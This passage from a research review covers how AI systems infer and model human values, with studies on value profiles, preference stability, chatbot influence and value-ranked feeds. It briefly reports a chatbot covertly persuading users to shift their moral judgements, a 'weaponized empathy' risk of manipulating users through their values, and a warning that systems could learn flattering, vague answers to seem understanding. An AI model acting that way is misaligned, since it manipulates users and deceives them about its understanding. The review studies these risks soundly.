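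At the level of values, the rank correlation between the AI's ratings and the questionnaire was moderate, at about 0.58. Some of this is probably because most young people rank values in a similar order. Comparing each AI chart with the other participants' questionnaires would have shown how much. The AI also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition.

### When silence counts as indifference

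Participants could read the AI's reasons for each of its 57 answers, and some of its mistakes had a simple cause. One man rated the security and stability of his country 5 out of 6. The AI gave it 2 because the subject had never come up in his chats. But people who take national security for granted seldom talk about it with a friend, and they may still value it a great deal.

The questionnaire makes this mistake likely, since every item needs a rating from 1 to 6, with no option for "I don't know". A model that could leave items blank would produce a less impressive but more honest chart. Still, the AI could sometimes infer the right rating when a person hadn't discussed the topic. It matched another man's 5 on the same item by combining what it knew about his strategy games, his reading about the risks of AI and his plans for law school.

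Elsewhere the AI had evidence but gave it too much or too little weight. It rated one participant low on wealth partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. It gave another a 2 for caring about nature, although he had given himself a 6 and thought his talk about meditation should have made this clear. One woman had joked that she existed as if embarrassed to exist. The AI gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed, while she had given herself a 3. It had mistaken her private embarrassment for a concern about what others think, and the interface showed 95% confidence in the answer.

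### When an explanation changes the answer

The man who had given national security a 5 read the AI's explanation and began to agree with it, saying, "I just don't think about it." He may not think about it, but that isn't a reason to lower the rating. Other participants also revised their view of themselves immediately. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) reports that several noticed the AI's influence while it was happening.

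The explanations were unusually persuasive because the AI wrote them in the first person, often in the participant's own style. A reader who disagreed had to contradict something that sounded like her. For the item on shame, for example, the AI wrote "Oh my god, yeah. That's so me."

Some people had good reasons to change their minds, such as those who realised they had misunderstood a question. One woman had rated nature 5 but thought the AI's 2 was fair, since she cared about nature but didn't do much for it. The 2 is a correction only if the rating should measure what she does rather than what she cares about. If we only ask people whether they now agree, we can't tell whether they understand themselves better or have given in to a fluent argument.

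An experiment could separate them by having the AI write, for some items, an equally fluent explanation for a rating it had not inferred from the chats. If participants came to agree with these ratings as often as with the real ones, their agreement would be weak evidence for the model. Yun and colleagues instead recommend making explanations harder to accept without thinking, by giving reasons against a rating as well as for it, showing uncertainty, and asking users for their own answer first. By the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, but they had also read many of its explanations.

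### Would someone else's profile have done as well?

People readily believe that vague, mostly flattering descriptions fit them, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. In a 1949 demonstration, Bertram Forer gave his students a personality test and then handed them all the same description. On average, they rated its accuracy above 4 out of 5.

A value profile can easily be so general that it fits most people. "You care about fairness, but you know that rules sometimes have to bend" would suit a lecturer and most of her students. In Klingefjord and colleagues' study, 95% of participants felt well represented by a merged values card, but we can't tell how much the card captured without knowing how many would have felt well represented by a stranger's card.

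Yun and colleagues' random answers partly control for this. Some participants gave the random answers middling ratings because they were nice or general enough to fit any values, but participants rated answers based on their own data much higher. The opposite profiles are a weaker control, because a profile that reverses what most people care about will look wrong to nearly everyone.

A stronger test would be a line-up, in which each participant is shown her own profile with four other participants' profiles and tries to pick out hers. Someone who guessed would have a 20% chance of being right. If 20 participants all guessed, about 4 would be right on average, and there would be only about a 3% chance that 8 or more were right.

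The organisers would first have to remove biographical clues, such as a person's job or pets, or people would use them to find their profile. They would also have to choose the other profiles with care. Sorensen and colleagues found that for toxicity and political opinions, sorting everyone into eight shared profiles predicted their ratings about as well as giving each person her own, so a participant in such a group might fail to find her profile because several others describe her equally well. The test would be more informative if it included both similar and very different profiles, since people should find their own more easily as the others become less like it.

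Participants could also rate all the profiles without knowing whose they are. Here are invented average ratings, from 1 to 5, for two systems:

| | Own profile | Other people's profiles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 4.6 | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| System B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

System A would score higher in a satisfaction survey because everybody likes its profiles, but system B describes individuals better.

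A person who picks the right profile has only matched it to her picture of herself, which may be wrong. She may also reject an accurate profile because she doesn't want to be that person, much as the shelter director at Food Rescue preferred rules that predicted his choices less well. Recognition is evidence about whether a model is acceptable to the person it describes, but testing its accuracy also requires checking how well it predicts choices she hasn't made yet.

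### A questionnaire for perceived alignment

Line-ups take some organising, and most researchers will simply ask people whether a system seems to share their values. Until recently, researchers wrote new questions for each study, so nobody could compare answers across studies. Hegemann and colleagues built their scale, published in October 2026, to fix this. They collected 1,429 questions from earlier questionnaires, cut them to 274, and had seven experts judge how relevant each was, which left 106. Members of the public then used those questions to rate systems such as a household robot and a travel chatbot, and statistical analysis reduced the set to 13 questions.

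Eight of the 13 statements are about understanding, such as "[This system/agent] knows why I prefer a certain action." The other five are about what the system does, such as "[This system/agent] led me away from what I wanted." People answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements about actions are all negative, so the researcher subtracts those answers from 6. The overall score is the average of the two parts.

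Suppose the lecturer's answers about understanding average 4, and her agreement with the complaints about the assistant's actions averages 4.5. Her score for actions is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5, and her overall score is (4 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.75. The two separate scores are more useful here than the overall score, since they show that she feels understood but rejects what the assistant did.

The answers within each part are consistent, with reliability coefficients of 0.89 for understanding and 0.91 for actions. To check that the scale responds to real differences, the researchers showed each of 658 people one of four scenes. In two, a self-driving car turned left either carefully or riskily. In the other two, a travel chatbot either planned a budget trip to London, England, or mistakenly planned a trip to London, Ontario, and ignored the budget. The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between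 two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group.

| Comparison | Understanding | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Careful car against risky car | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Right London against wrong London | 0.45 | 0.96 |

Ratings of actions changed most, as expected, because the systems differed mainly in what they did. The largest difference came from booking the wrong London, which is a mistake rather than a conflict of values, so the scale seems to measure ordinary incompetence as well as misalignment. Its scores also correlate with trust in the system, at 0.64 for actions and 0.60 for understanding.

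The wording of the statements may explain some of the split into two parts. All the statements about understanding are positive, and all the remaining ones about actions are negative, because the researchers dropped the only positive one, which fitted poorly. People often respond differently to negative statements, whatever they are about. Adding a few negative statements about understanding and a few positive ones about actions would show how much of the split comes from the wording.

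A six-item version of the scale gives nearly the same overall scores, but its understanding part did not reliably distinguish the careful car from the risky one. All the participants lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. They judged scenes they had watched or read about, not models of their own values, so the scale still needs testing for that purpose. Hegemann and colleagues suggest using it to evaluate digital twins, software meant to act as a particular person would.

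They also suggest using the scores to train AI systems, but warn that a system could learn to appear understanding without understanding anything, for example by giving vague and flattering answers. They therefore recommend combining the scale with measures of behaviour that don't depend on the user's impression.

### Who else sees the portrait?

People may dislike a model because it describes them too well. Fourteen of Yun and colleagues' 20 participants said they did not feel uneasy about seeing an AI analyse their conversations, but 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles. One woman said Day had seemed like a person while it was taking notes "in the background". Another was happy to share her feelings with an AI as long as nobody could identify her.

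The interviewers asked participants to imagine showing their topic graph to employers, friends or family. Many wanted the graph to be as accurate as possible for their own use, but to choose what others could see. This makes some tests of accuracy difficult to run, since a line-up, for example, requires showing people's profiles to strangers. Sorensen and colleagues propose shared profiles partly because a description of a large group reveals less about any one member.

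Yun and colleagues also describe a risk they call "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses information about a person's values to influence her or get her to reveal more. They want users to be able to see and limit what a system infers about them, and to withdraw their consent. These rights would not cover everyone in the data. Participants told Day about a mother's politics and a roommate's habits, and a system can use such remarks to infer the values of people who never agreed to take part and cannot correct it.

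## Are people's answers stable enough to model?

Some participants in Yun and colleagues' study changed a rating after reading the AI's explanation of it. People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them, which makes it harder to say what a model of their values should match.

Suppose the lecturer says on Monday that she would refuse an extension to a student with flu, and on Thursday that she would grant it. The modeller can't tell from these two answers alone why they differ. She may have answered carelessly on one of the days, or found the case too close to call. Both are noise, which the modeller should average out. She may have changed her mind after meeting a student who worked through the flu and failed, in which case the model should follow her new answer. Or the way she was asked may have influenced her answer, for instance because Thursday's interview opened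 with a story about illness, in which case the modeller should use a different interview.

### What noise does to an accuracy figure

Builders often test a model against answers from a single session. If some of those answers are mistakes, the model is scored as wrong where it correctly describes the person's view.

The learned models at 412 Food Rescue matched 83% of people's new choices on average. Suppose that those people would repeat a choice 85% of the time if they saw the same pair again (an invented figure). Assume also that a person has a settled answer to every pair, that she departs from it with the same probability e each time, and that her slips are unrelated to each other and to the model's mistakes. Her two answers match if both are settled answers or both are slips:

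(1 − e)² + e² = 0.85, which gives e ≈ 0.08

A model that knew all her settled answers would match only 92% of one session. A less perfect model scores when it is right and she doesn't slip, and also when it is wrong and she does. Solving for its real accuracy gives

real accuracy = (observed agreement − e) / (1 − 2e) = (0.83 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.89

The model looks wrong 17% of the time but is wrong about only 11% of her settled answers.

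The result depends on how the noise is spread across the pairs. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer on 70% of the pairs and picks at random on the other 30%. She still repeats herself 85% of the time (0.70 + 0.15), but the other figures change.

| | Occasional slips on every pair | Coin toss on 30% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats her own answer | 85% | 85% |
| Best possible match with one session | 92% | 85% |
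| Real accuracy behind an observed 83% | 89% of all pairs | 97% of the pairs she has settled |

If her inconsistency comes from occasional slips, a perfect model agrees with her more often than she agrees with herself, because only one of the two sets of answers being compared contains slips. If it comes from coin tosses, nearly all of the model's apparent errors are on pairs where she has no settled answer. Researchers have to ask the same questions many times to tell which column applies.

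### The same patients, up to twenty times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked people which of two invented kidney patients should get a transplant when only one could have it. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, which had 52 people in the analysis, six of the pairs came back twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions to make these pairs harder to recognise.

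For each repeated pair of patients, the researchers counted how often a participant departed from her more frequent choice. This happened less than 1% of the time on three easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the participants. A simple test and retest would make people look less steady, because someone who departs from her usual choice 14% of the time gives matching answers on two random occasions only about 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²).

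Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. People had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of cases. On the divisive pairs, they also took longer when they gave an answer that was unusual for them (13.7 seconds against 9.1 for one pair). The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five features. Answers were least stable when a person's own weights gave the two patients nearly equal scores (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43). This looks more like the right-hand column of the table than the left.

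Boerstler and colleagues point out that someone who finds two patients equally deserving may pick either one and still have a consistent view. A model could represent that view by reporting a tie, but how a hospital breaks the tie matters to the patients.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time. However, models fitted to only 60 answers are imprecise. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, the session models agreed only 88.6% of the time. More than half of the disagreement could therefore come from the small amount of data rather than from changes in people's answers.

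Models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time, and the researchers were surprised that people resembled themselves only slightly more than they resembled others. However, the researchers fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which gave those models several times as many answers to learn from. The comparison therefore probably understates how much people resemble themselves.

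Instability on close calls is a problem because these questions are also the most informative. They show where a person switches from favoring one patient to favoring the other, so there is reason to select them in active learning, where software chooses which questions to ask. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) concludes that designers should consider how much people's answers are likely to vary before using active learning.

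### Do the models go out of date?

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by much the same team, analysed 404 people who had completed at least three sessions, on average 45 hours apart. The patients now had eight features, including past violent crimes, and six pairs again came back twice per session. People departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Their choices were less stable on pairs that were difficult by their own weights, and somewhat less stable if they took longer to answer or relied on more features.

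To see how unstable answers affect a model, the researchers split participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how closely the models fitted to their successive sessions agreed with each other. They then trained a small neural network for each person. The error rate of these networks was 16 percentage points higher for people in the unstable half on both measures than for people in the stable half on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points, but that model made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

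The 16 points come partly from how people were grouped. If the models of someone's sessions differ from each other, a model trained on some of her answers will naturally predict the rest less accurately. A more informative result is that, in three of four tests, errors for the least stable group grew as more questions passed after training. Constant noise would cause a constant number of errors, so something about these people's answers was shifting, though it could have been their attention rather than their views.

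The more consistent participants also changed over the sessions, relying more and more on the one feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have been getting tired and taking a shortcut, in which case a model should imitate their earlier answers. Or they may have been working out what they cared about, in which case it should imitate the later ones. The choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

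Comparing answers to the repeated pairs within and between sessions could separate noise from a change of mind more directly. Noise should make answers differ about as often within a session as between weeks, while a lasting change of mind should show up mainly between sessions. Neither paper makes this comparison in its main results.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Unlike kidney patients shown on a screen, a conversational interviewer responds to what people say. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, September 2026) tested whether an ordinary, well-behaved chatbot changes the values people report. In the study, 200 US adults read three real dilemmas from people seeking advice. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes living where they are. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered 19 of the 57 PVQ-RR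 items, a different third each time.

Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 people talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything, and the instructions named no values. A fourth group read a fixed AI-written text that restated considerations already in the dilemma.

The researchers measured how far each person put personal concerns ahead of social ones. In this score, each group of values counts in proportion to its number of items:

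personal focus = (4 × openness to change + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Compared with the readers' scores, personal focus rose by 0.43 points on the six-point scale after people talked to ChatGPT, 0.38 after Claude and 0.31 after Gemini, which are moderate effects (d between 0.37 and 0.51). People mainly gave higher ratings to self-enhancement values such as achievement, while their uncentred ratings of concern for others barely fell. The score subtracts one average from another, so centring cancels out and can't have produced the shift.

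The shift had disappeared by the end of the next round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI. The differences from the readers then ranged from −0.06 to +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the conversation mattered. The chat groups spent almost four minutes longer on the second round, so the design can't separate the effect of the exchange from that of extra time to think. The chatbots could also raise considerations that weren't in the fixed text. Rahman and colleagues suspect that all three models lean towards Western, individualistic values, but they didn't test whether this caused the shift.

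Even a shift this brief is a problem for methods that measure values right after a conversation, such as having a chatbot interview people and then write down their values. Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring values before the conversation, by some independent method, or after a delay.

### Why did another experiment find lasting effects?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment in which 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four others with a neutral one. Their judgements moved in the direction the persuasive chatbot argued for, whether stricter or more lenient. Two weeks later the effects had grown, from a range of d = 0.74–1.58 to 1.04–2.07. The neutral conversations didn't change people's judgements. Participants didn't notice that the first chatbot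 was trying to persuade them, and they found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

The obvious difference is intent, since one chatbot argued for a conclusion and the others avoided one. Rahman and colleagues review earlier research consistent with this, in which a 30-minute exercise designed to strengthen people's concern for others still had detectable effects four weeks later.

The experiments also measured different things. Despite the paper's title, the 53 participants gave judgements about particular scenarios, and someone can remember a judgement and repeat it. Rahman and colleagues asked about general values, and by their last measurement people had moved on to a new dilemma. The shift may have faded with time, or it may have been tied to the earlier dilemma and would have returned if people had gone back to it. The persuasion study needs repeating because it is small and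 its effects, surprisingly, grew without further conversation. An experiment that gave directive and non-directive chatbots the same scenarios, and measured both judgements and values two weeks later, would show which of these differences matters.

Hearing others' answers can influence people even without a conversation. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, had people in Russia answer moral dilemmas after hearing the answers of a group or of a supposed AI that was really a set of recordings. People went along with the AI more when its answers came with reasons, and then they did so nearly as much as with the group.

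### Remembering before judging

Some researchers change the setting to try to get answers that draw on more of a person's experience. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful short posts about immigration, religion or gender were. The researchers wrote the posts to be ambiguous, so that a reader with personal experience of the subject might understand them differently from one without.

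Sixty of the annotators first went through a procedure called AXLE. They read about a dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants, and a chatbot asked them up to five questions about how the dispute related to their lives. A language model turned their answers into a short first-person account, which they could see while they rated the posts. The other 44 rated the posts without doing this first.

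AXLE made annotators agree less, although training usually makes them agree more. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.066 with AXLE and 0.111 without it. Both values are close to zero, as expected for posts chosen to divide people. Munir and colleagues report that AXLE also lowered agreement on the posts about religion and gender, but don't say whether it did for those about immigration, which more than half of the annotators rated.

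The labels were also more varied with AXLE. The researchers measured variety with entropy, which is 0 bits if everyone picks the same label, 1 bit if people split evenly between two, and 2.32 bits if they spread evenly over all five. Average entropy was 1.88 bits without AXLE and 2.05 with it, and it was higher with AXLE for 20 of the 30 posts.

Munir and colleagues think the procedure brought out differences that quick labelling hides. In a set of 240 written explanations from 24 of the annotators, 51% of the AXLE group's explanations appealed to the annotator's own experience, group or knowledge of how such posts are used, compared with 21% of the other group's. This is weak evidence by itself, because people tend to mention their experience when they have just discussed it and can still read about it on the screen.

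AXLE raised average harm ratings from 2.78 to 3.12, perhaps because annotators guessed what the researchers wanted. This would fit the posts on religion, where ratings became harsher together, but not the posts on gender, where the average hardly changed and entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits. The conversation seems to have moved annotators' ratings of the gender posts in different directions.

More noise would also produce greater variety. The annotators who used AXLE didn't write less or rush, which is evidence against inattention, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to rate the posts again. If AXLE brings out settled views, a person's ratings should be at least as repeatable with it as without it.

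### Does reflection reveal values or make them?

People may hold values that a quick answer misses and that reflection helps them express. Or they may partly work out what they value while answering, in which case different questions would have led them to different values. The participants who refined their idea of respect while talking to Blair and colleagues' system fit either explanation, and so do the AXLE annotators.

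How long a change in someone's answer lasts doesn't show whether reflection revealed a value they already held. A chatbot that argued for a conclusion produced changes that were still there two weeks later, and people can forget a real insight. A better test is whether conversations with different starting points lead to the same value, as they should if it was already there.

Suppose researchers randomly assign lecturers to two ten-minute conversations about whether to grant a late extension. One starts with the student's circumstances, and the other with fairness to students who met the deadline. A third group thinks about the case alone for ten minutes, and a fourth does something unrelated. Everyone answers before, immediately afterwards and two weeks later, and some questions come up twice in each session so that the researchers can estimate noise. Here is the (invented) share of lecturers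 who would grant the extension after two weeks, if half of each group would have granted it at the start:

| If reflection mostly... | Circumstances first | Fairness first | Unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| reveals values | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| makes values | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| has only a passing effect | 50% | 50% | 50% |

This works only if the two conversations push people toward different answers. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, three chatbots from three companies moved people in the same direction, but the shift soon disappeared. A bias common to all three models would have produced the same agreement as the discovery of a shared truth. The group that thinks alone would help to detect such a bias.

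The answer may also vary from question to question. The kidney studies suggest that people have settled views on easy cases, so a conversation is unlikely to construct new ones. It can do so more easily on close calls, which people reflect on because they don't yet know what they think.

A person could still be glad to hold a value that formed during a conversation. Researchers could check by telling participants which answer the conversation had pushed them towards, then asking the question again. If a lecturer learns that the chatbot steered her towards granting the extension and still wants to grant it, she has at least had a chance to reject its influence.

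## Are the models useful to the people they describe?

A model of someone's values is useful to her if she is better off with it than with no model or a simpler one, after accounting for the effort it takes her. She can recognise herself in the model, and still accept it after thinking it over, without benefiting from it.

In an invented example, an assistant that knows the lecturer's values saves her 50 minutes of email a week, but she spends 20 minutes checking its replies, a net gain of 30. A plain assistant whose only rule is to pass on any message that mentions illness saves her 35 minutes and needs 10 minutes of checking, a net gain of 25. The benefit of modelling her values is therefore 5 minutes a week, not 50. She may like the first assistant much better because it seems to understand her, but that is separate from how much time it saves.

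The strongest evidence that a model is useful is an improved outcome, such as time saved or better well-being, measured against a comparison group. A changed decision is weaker evidence, because the new decision may not be better. Stated satisfaction is weaker still, because people may just enjoy the attention or feeling in control.

### Ranking a feed by values

Most of the experiments concern social media. Platforms rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, instead let people choose which of the 19 Schwartz values they want to see more or less of. Each value has a slider that runs from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.25. GPT-4o scores every post from 0 to 6 on each value, and the software computes

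score of a post = sum over the 19 values of (slider weight × strength of the value in the post)

The posts then appear in order of their scores, and tied posts keep the platform's order. Suppose the lecturer sets caring to 1, achievement to 0.5 and dominance to −1, and leaves the other sliders at 0. Here are three invented posts, in the order the platform would show them:

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Dominance | Score | New place |
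|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We crushed our rivals. Learn to crush yours" | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2.5 − 6 = −3.5 | 3 |
| "My old student just won a prize!" | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 |
| "Our street is cooking for Tom after his surgery" | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 1 |

The result depends on GPT-4o's reading of the posts. If the lecturer sees more affection in the second post and would have given it 5 for caring, its score should be 8 and it should come first. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while a single rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. But a score can be close to the average and still be wrong for the person whose feed it sorts. A personalised classifier like the one Epstein and colleagues built might help. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues didn't use one, though they suggest something similar for groups of users.

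### Did people notice the difference?

In the first experiment, 141 people filled in the PVQ-RR and then compared two versions of their own feed on X, one in the platform's order and one ranked by one of their four highest-rated values. They correctly identified which feed contained more of that value 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. They did best on values with an obvious subject or tone, such as caring (89.7%), and worse on independent action (62.0%). For interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting people, they did no better than guessing.

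In the second experiment, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Some could move only one slider, others up to five or all 19. They then saw new pairs of feeds and tried to pick the one that used their settings. They were right 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

These figures are less impressive than they sound, because guessing already gives 50%. If people either recognise their feed or toss a coin, then

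share of trials with real recognition = 2 × accuracy − 1

This is about 52% in the first experiment and only 27% in the second. Yet the sliders rearranged the feeds thoroughly. For the 47 people who could move all 19, the rank correlation between the new order and the platform's averaged 0.06. This doesn't show that the new order was better, since sorting posts by length would probably also give a correlation near zero. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues nevertheless conclude from it that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see.

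The settings correlated only moderately with people's questionnaire answers, at 0.39 on average. That makes sense, since someone can care a great deal about security without wanting to read about burglaries. A platform therefore shouldn't take a feed's weights straight from a general values questionnaire.

Each experiment took a single session and mainly measured whether people recognised the feed, not whether they preferred it or benefited from it.

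### Did people prefer the result?

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave people a longer list of 78 values. They started with 145 values from six frameworks, including psychologists' lists and studies of what members of online communities value. They then dropped those that a single post can't express and merged those that usually appeared together. The list includes "wisdom", "adding humor" and "spam, reposts, bots". Users choose the values they want more or less of and set the weights. A language model scores each post 0, 1 or 2 on the chosen values. A browser extension adds up the weighted scores and reorders the live feed on X within about ten seconds.

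Twelve people tried one of the six frameworks and then the full library, and ten preferred the library. Because they all used the library second, they were more practised by the time they reached it. The comparison also didn't include having no value model, so it can't show whether either option is better than none.

In a larger study, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library. The library seemed to let people be more precise. People with only one framework gave "equality" an average weight of 0.50, while those with the library gave it 0.07, perhaps because they could choose narrower values such as tolerance or compassion. The study had no group with an unaltered feed, and Kolluri and colleagues leave open whether people would go back to engagement ranking after a while.

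Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a better comparison with a simpler model in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*. They asked 400 people to describe the feed they wanted on Bluesky, a platform that allows custom feeds. A chatbot then interviewed some of them about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what kinds of post would spoil it. The rest got similar advice in writing and revised their descriptions alone. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed based on the interview, 29% preferred the one based on their original description, and 23% were neutral. In the other group, preferences were split almost evenly, so a second attempt doesn't explain the improvement. The interview helped most when people's first description had left out something specific to them.

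This is good evidence that asking people careful questions produces a feed they like more, although the feeds reflected all kinds of wishes about content, not just values. People may also like custom feeds partly because they made them. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports that young adults were mostly more satisfied with news feeds they had curated than with one designed to maximise engagement. Their satisfaction seemed closely tied to how much control they felt they had.

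Custom feeds also take work. *Bonsai* (2025) describes a tool that builds feeds from plain-language requests. Participants found the tool easy to start with. Five were satisfied with their first feed and decided improving it wasn't worth the effort. Another six found their first feed fell short and either stopped using it or made a new one.

### Effects over days and months

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) followed 15 people on YouTube Shorts for ten days. Its browser extension keeps a list of what a person wants to see more of or avoid, and asks brief questions while she scrolls. For example, if she watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, it may offer to add "avoid video games" to her list. The extension adds and removes videos, and also simulates viewing so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of what she asked for. The comparison group used a version in which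 people had to update their preferences and start this process themselves.

| | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Changes to preferences per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |

The second row shows a change in behaviour, which is stronger evidence than satisfaction. The third row shows how little people use controls they have to remember, since an average of 0.14 is equivalent to one change among seven people. The two groups rated their versions about equally easy to use (84.1 and 83.2 out of 100 on a standard usability scale), so the extra questions don't seem to have made browsing tedious.

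Researchers need far larger studies to find out whether a feed makes people better off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings for six months around the 2024 US election. The researchers chose the goals of these rankings, such as promoting posts that appeal to both Republicans and Democrats, so the study did not test feeds based on users' own values. It is still a guide to how such a test could work and how large an effect to expect.

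The new rankings slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. A feed can therefore achieve a social goal while its users enjoy it a little less, and the reverse is also possible. This is another reason to measure benefit separately from liking.

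Effects this small are hard to detect. As a rule of thumb, an experiment with two groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations if

people per group ≈ 16 / d²

Reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 400 people in each group, and detecting a difference of 0.04 requires about 10,000. Also surveying people before the experiment, as Stray and colleagues did, reduces these numbers. With seven or eight people per group, a study can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, which would be a very large effect for a change to a video feed.

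A large trial of value sliders would also need a group whose feeds secretly followed someone else's settings, with participants agreeing beforehand that this might happen. If that group's well-being improved just as much, the benefit would come from having sliders or seeing a different mix of posts, not from a model of their own values.

### What a public consultation could gain

In a consultation, a count of residents' choices doesn't tell a municipality how they would react to a plan that wasn't among the options. Suppose 60% of residents recommend a wind farm, and half of these supporters write that they want energy independence while the other half mention sustainability. If the municipality later considers importing solar power, the 60% is of little help. The reasons suggest that the first half of the supporters might object and the second half might not. An estimate of value priorities,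 built from both choices and written reasons, could therefore improve a decision even though the choices alone had seemed clear. (The case is invented.)

The policy experts who rated Liscio and colleagues' Axies lists had no decision to make, so their ratings measure only how useful they expected the lists to be. To test whether value estimates change decisions, researchers could give some officials a summary of residents' choices and others the same summary with the estimates added, then compare the plans they draw up.

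The estimates help residents only if officials use them in residents' favour. Officials who learn that opponents of a wind farm care about the landscape can move the turbines, or leave them in place and commission more flattering pictures. The people who benefit may also be different from the people modelled. In the food charity's simulation, more donations went to poorer areas, although nobody had modelled the people who eat the food.

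### Deciding for a patient who can't

A patient preference predictor is a model that estimates which treatment an incapacitated patient would choose if she could. Without the model, a relative or doctor usually tries to judge what she would have wanted, so the model has to do more than beat random guessing to be useful.

Suppose there are two possible treatments and 100 patients (again with invented numbers). Relatives would choose what the patient would have chosen in 70 cases, and the model would in 75. Both are right about 60 patients and both are wrong about 15. They disagree about the other 25, with the model right about 15 and the relatives about 10. If doctors always followed the model instead of the relatives, 15 patients would gain the treatment they wanted, but 10 would lose it. If relatives looked at the prediction but always kept to their original choice, no patient's treatment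 would change. Some relatives might feel less alone with the decision, but that would benefit them and not the patient being modelled.

Nobody can ask the patient afterwards whether the model was right. Researchers can ask healthy people what they would want in an imagined illness and try to predict their answers, but answers are least stable when the choice is close, and decisions about life support can be very close. A high score would show that the model predicts what healthy people say, but to show that it helps in care, researchers would have to compare families who see a prediction with families who don't.

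Patients also rarely help develop medical software. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who organise public participation in machine-learning projects. The interviewees found it harder to involve people a system affects indirectly than its direct users, and one said that patients were nowhere near taking part in developing algorithms. If a predictor's builders consulted only doctors, it might be convenient for hospitals but not something patients would want.

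### Is being modelled the same as having a say?

Even a useful model may be a poor substitute for taking part in a decision. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) analysed 56 publications on participation in AI and interviewed 12 people who had written some of them. They point out that researchers who poll people and combine their preferences mathematically still decide how to turn the result into a design. People in a discussion can instead challenge the options, hear new evidence and change their minds.

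One interviewee described a project much like the one at 412 Food Rescue. A participant trained a model of her preferences, and the model would then vote for her on how to allocate resources, for an unspecified time and even if her preferences changed. In some public-sector projects, the law already required officials to use a risk-assessment tool, so people could influence how it worked but not whether officials used it.

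There is a practical case for such models. Another interviewee called full participation "an absurd argument", because joining in every decision would leave people no time for their lives. A volunteer could not vote on 100 food donations a day, so without a model she would have no influence on most of them. Delgado and colleagues accept that this constraint is real and ask when a model can meaningfully represent a person.

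One answer is that it can do so if she can inspect it, correct it and withdraw it. The systems described so far differ a good deal in this respect:

| System | What she can inspect | What she can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | her preferences, the description of what counts as a match, and summaries of what the feed showed her | all her preferences, and mistaken matches, while she scrolls |
| Alexandria | her chosen values, their weights and the reordered feed | the values and weights, at any time |
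| Moral graph | her own values card | the card, before it becomes part of the graph |
| Food Rescue | graphs of her model and its predictions | the model, during the study |

Compass gives people the most control, and users of either browser extension can withdraw by removing it. Participants in Yun and colleagues' study could at least read the AI's reasons for its conclusions about them, while Epstein and colleagues' classifier gave people nothing to inspect.

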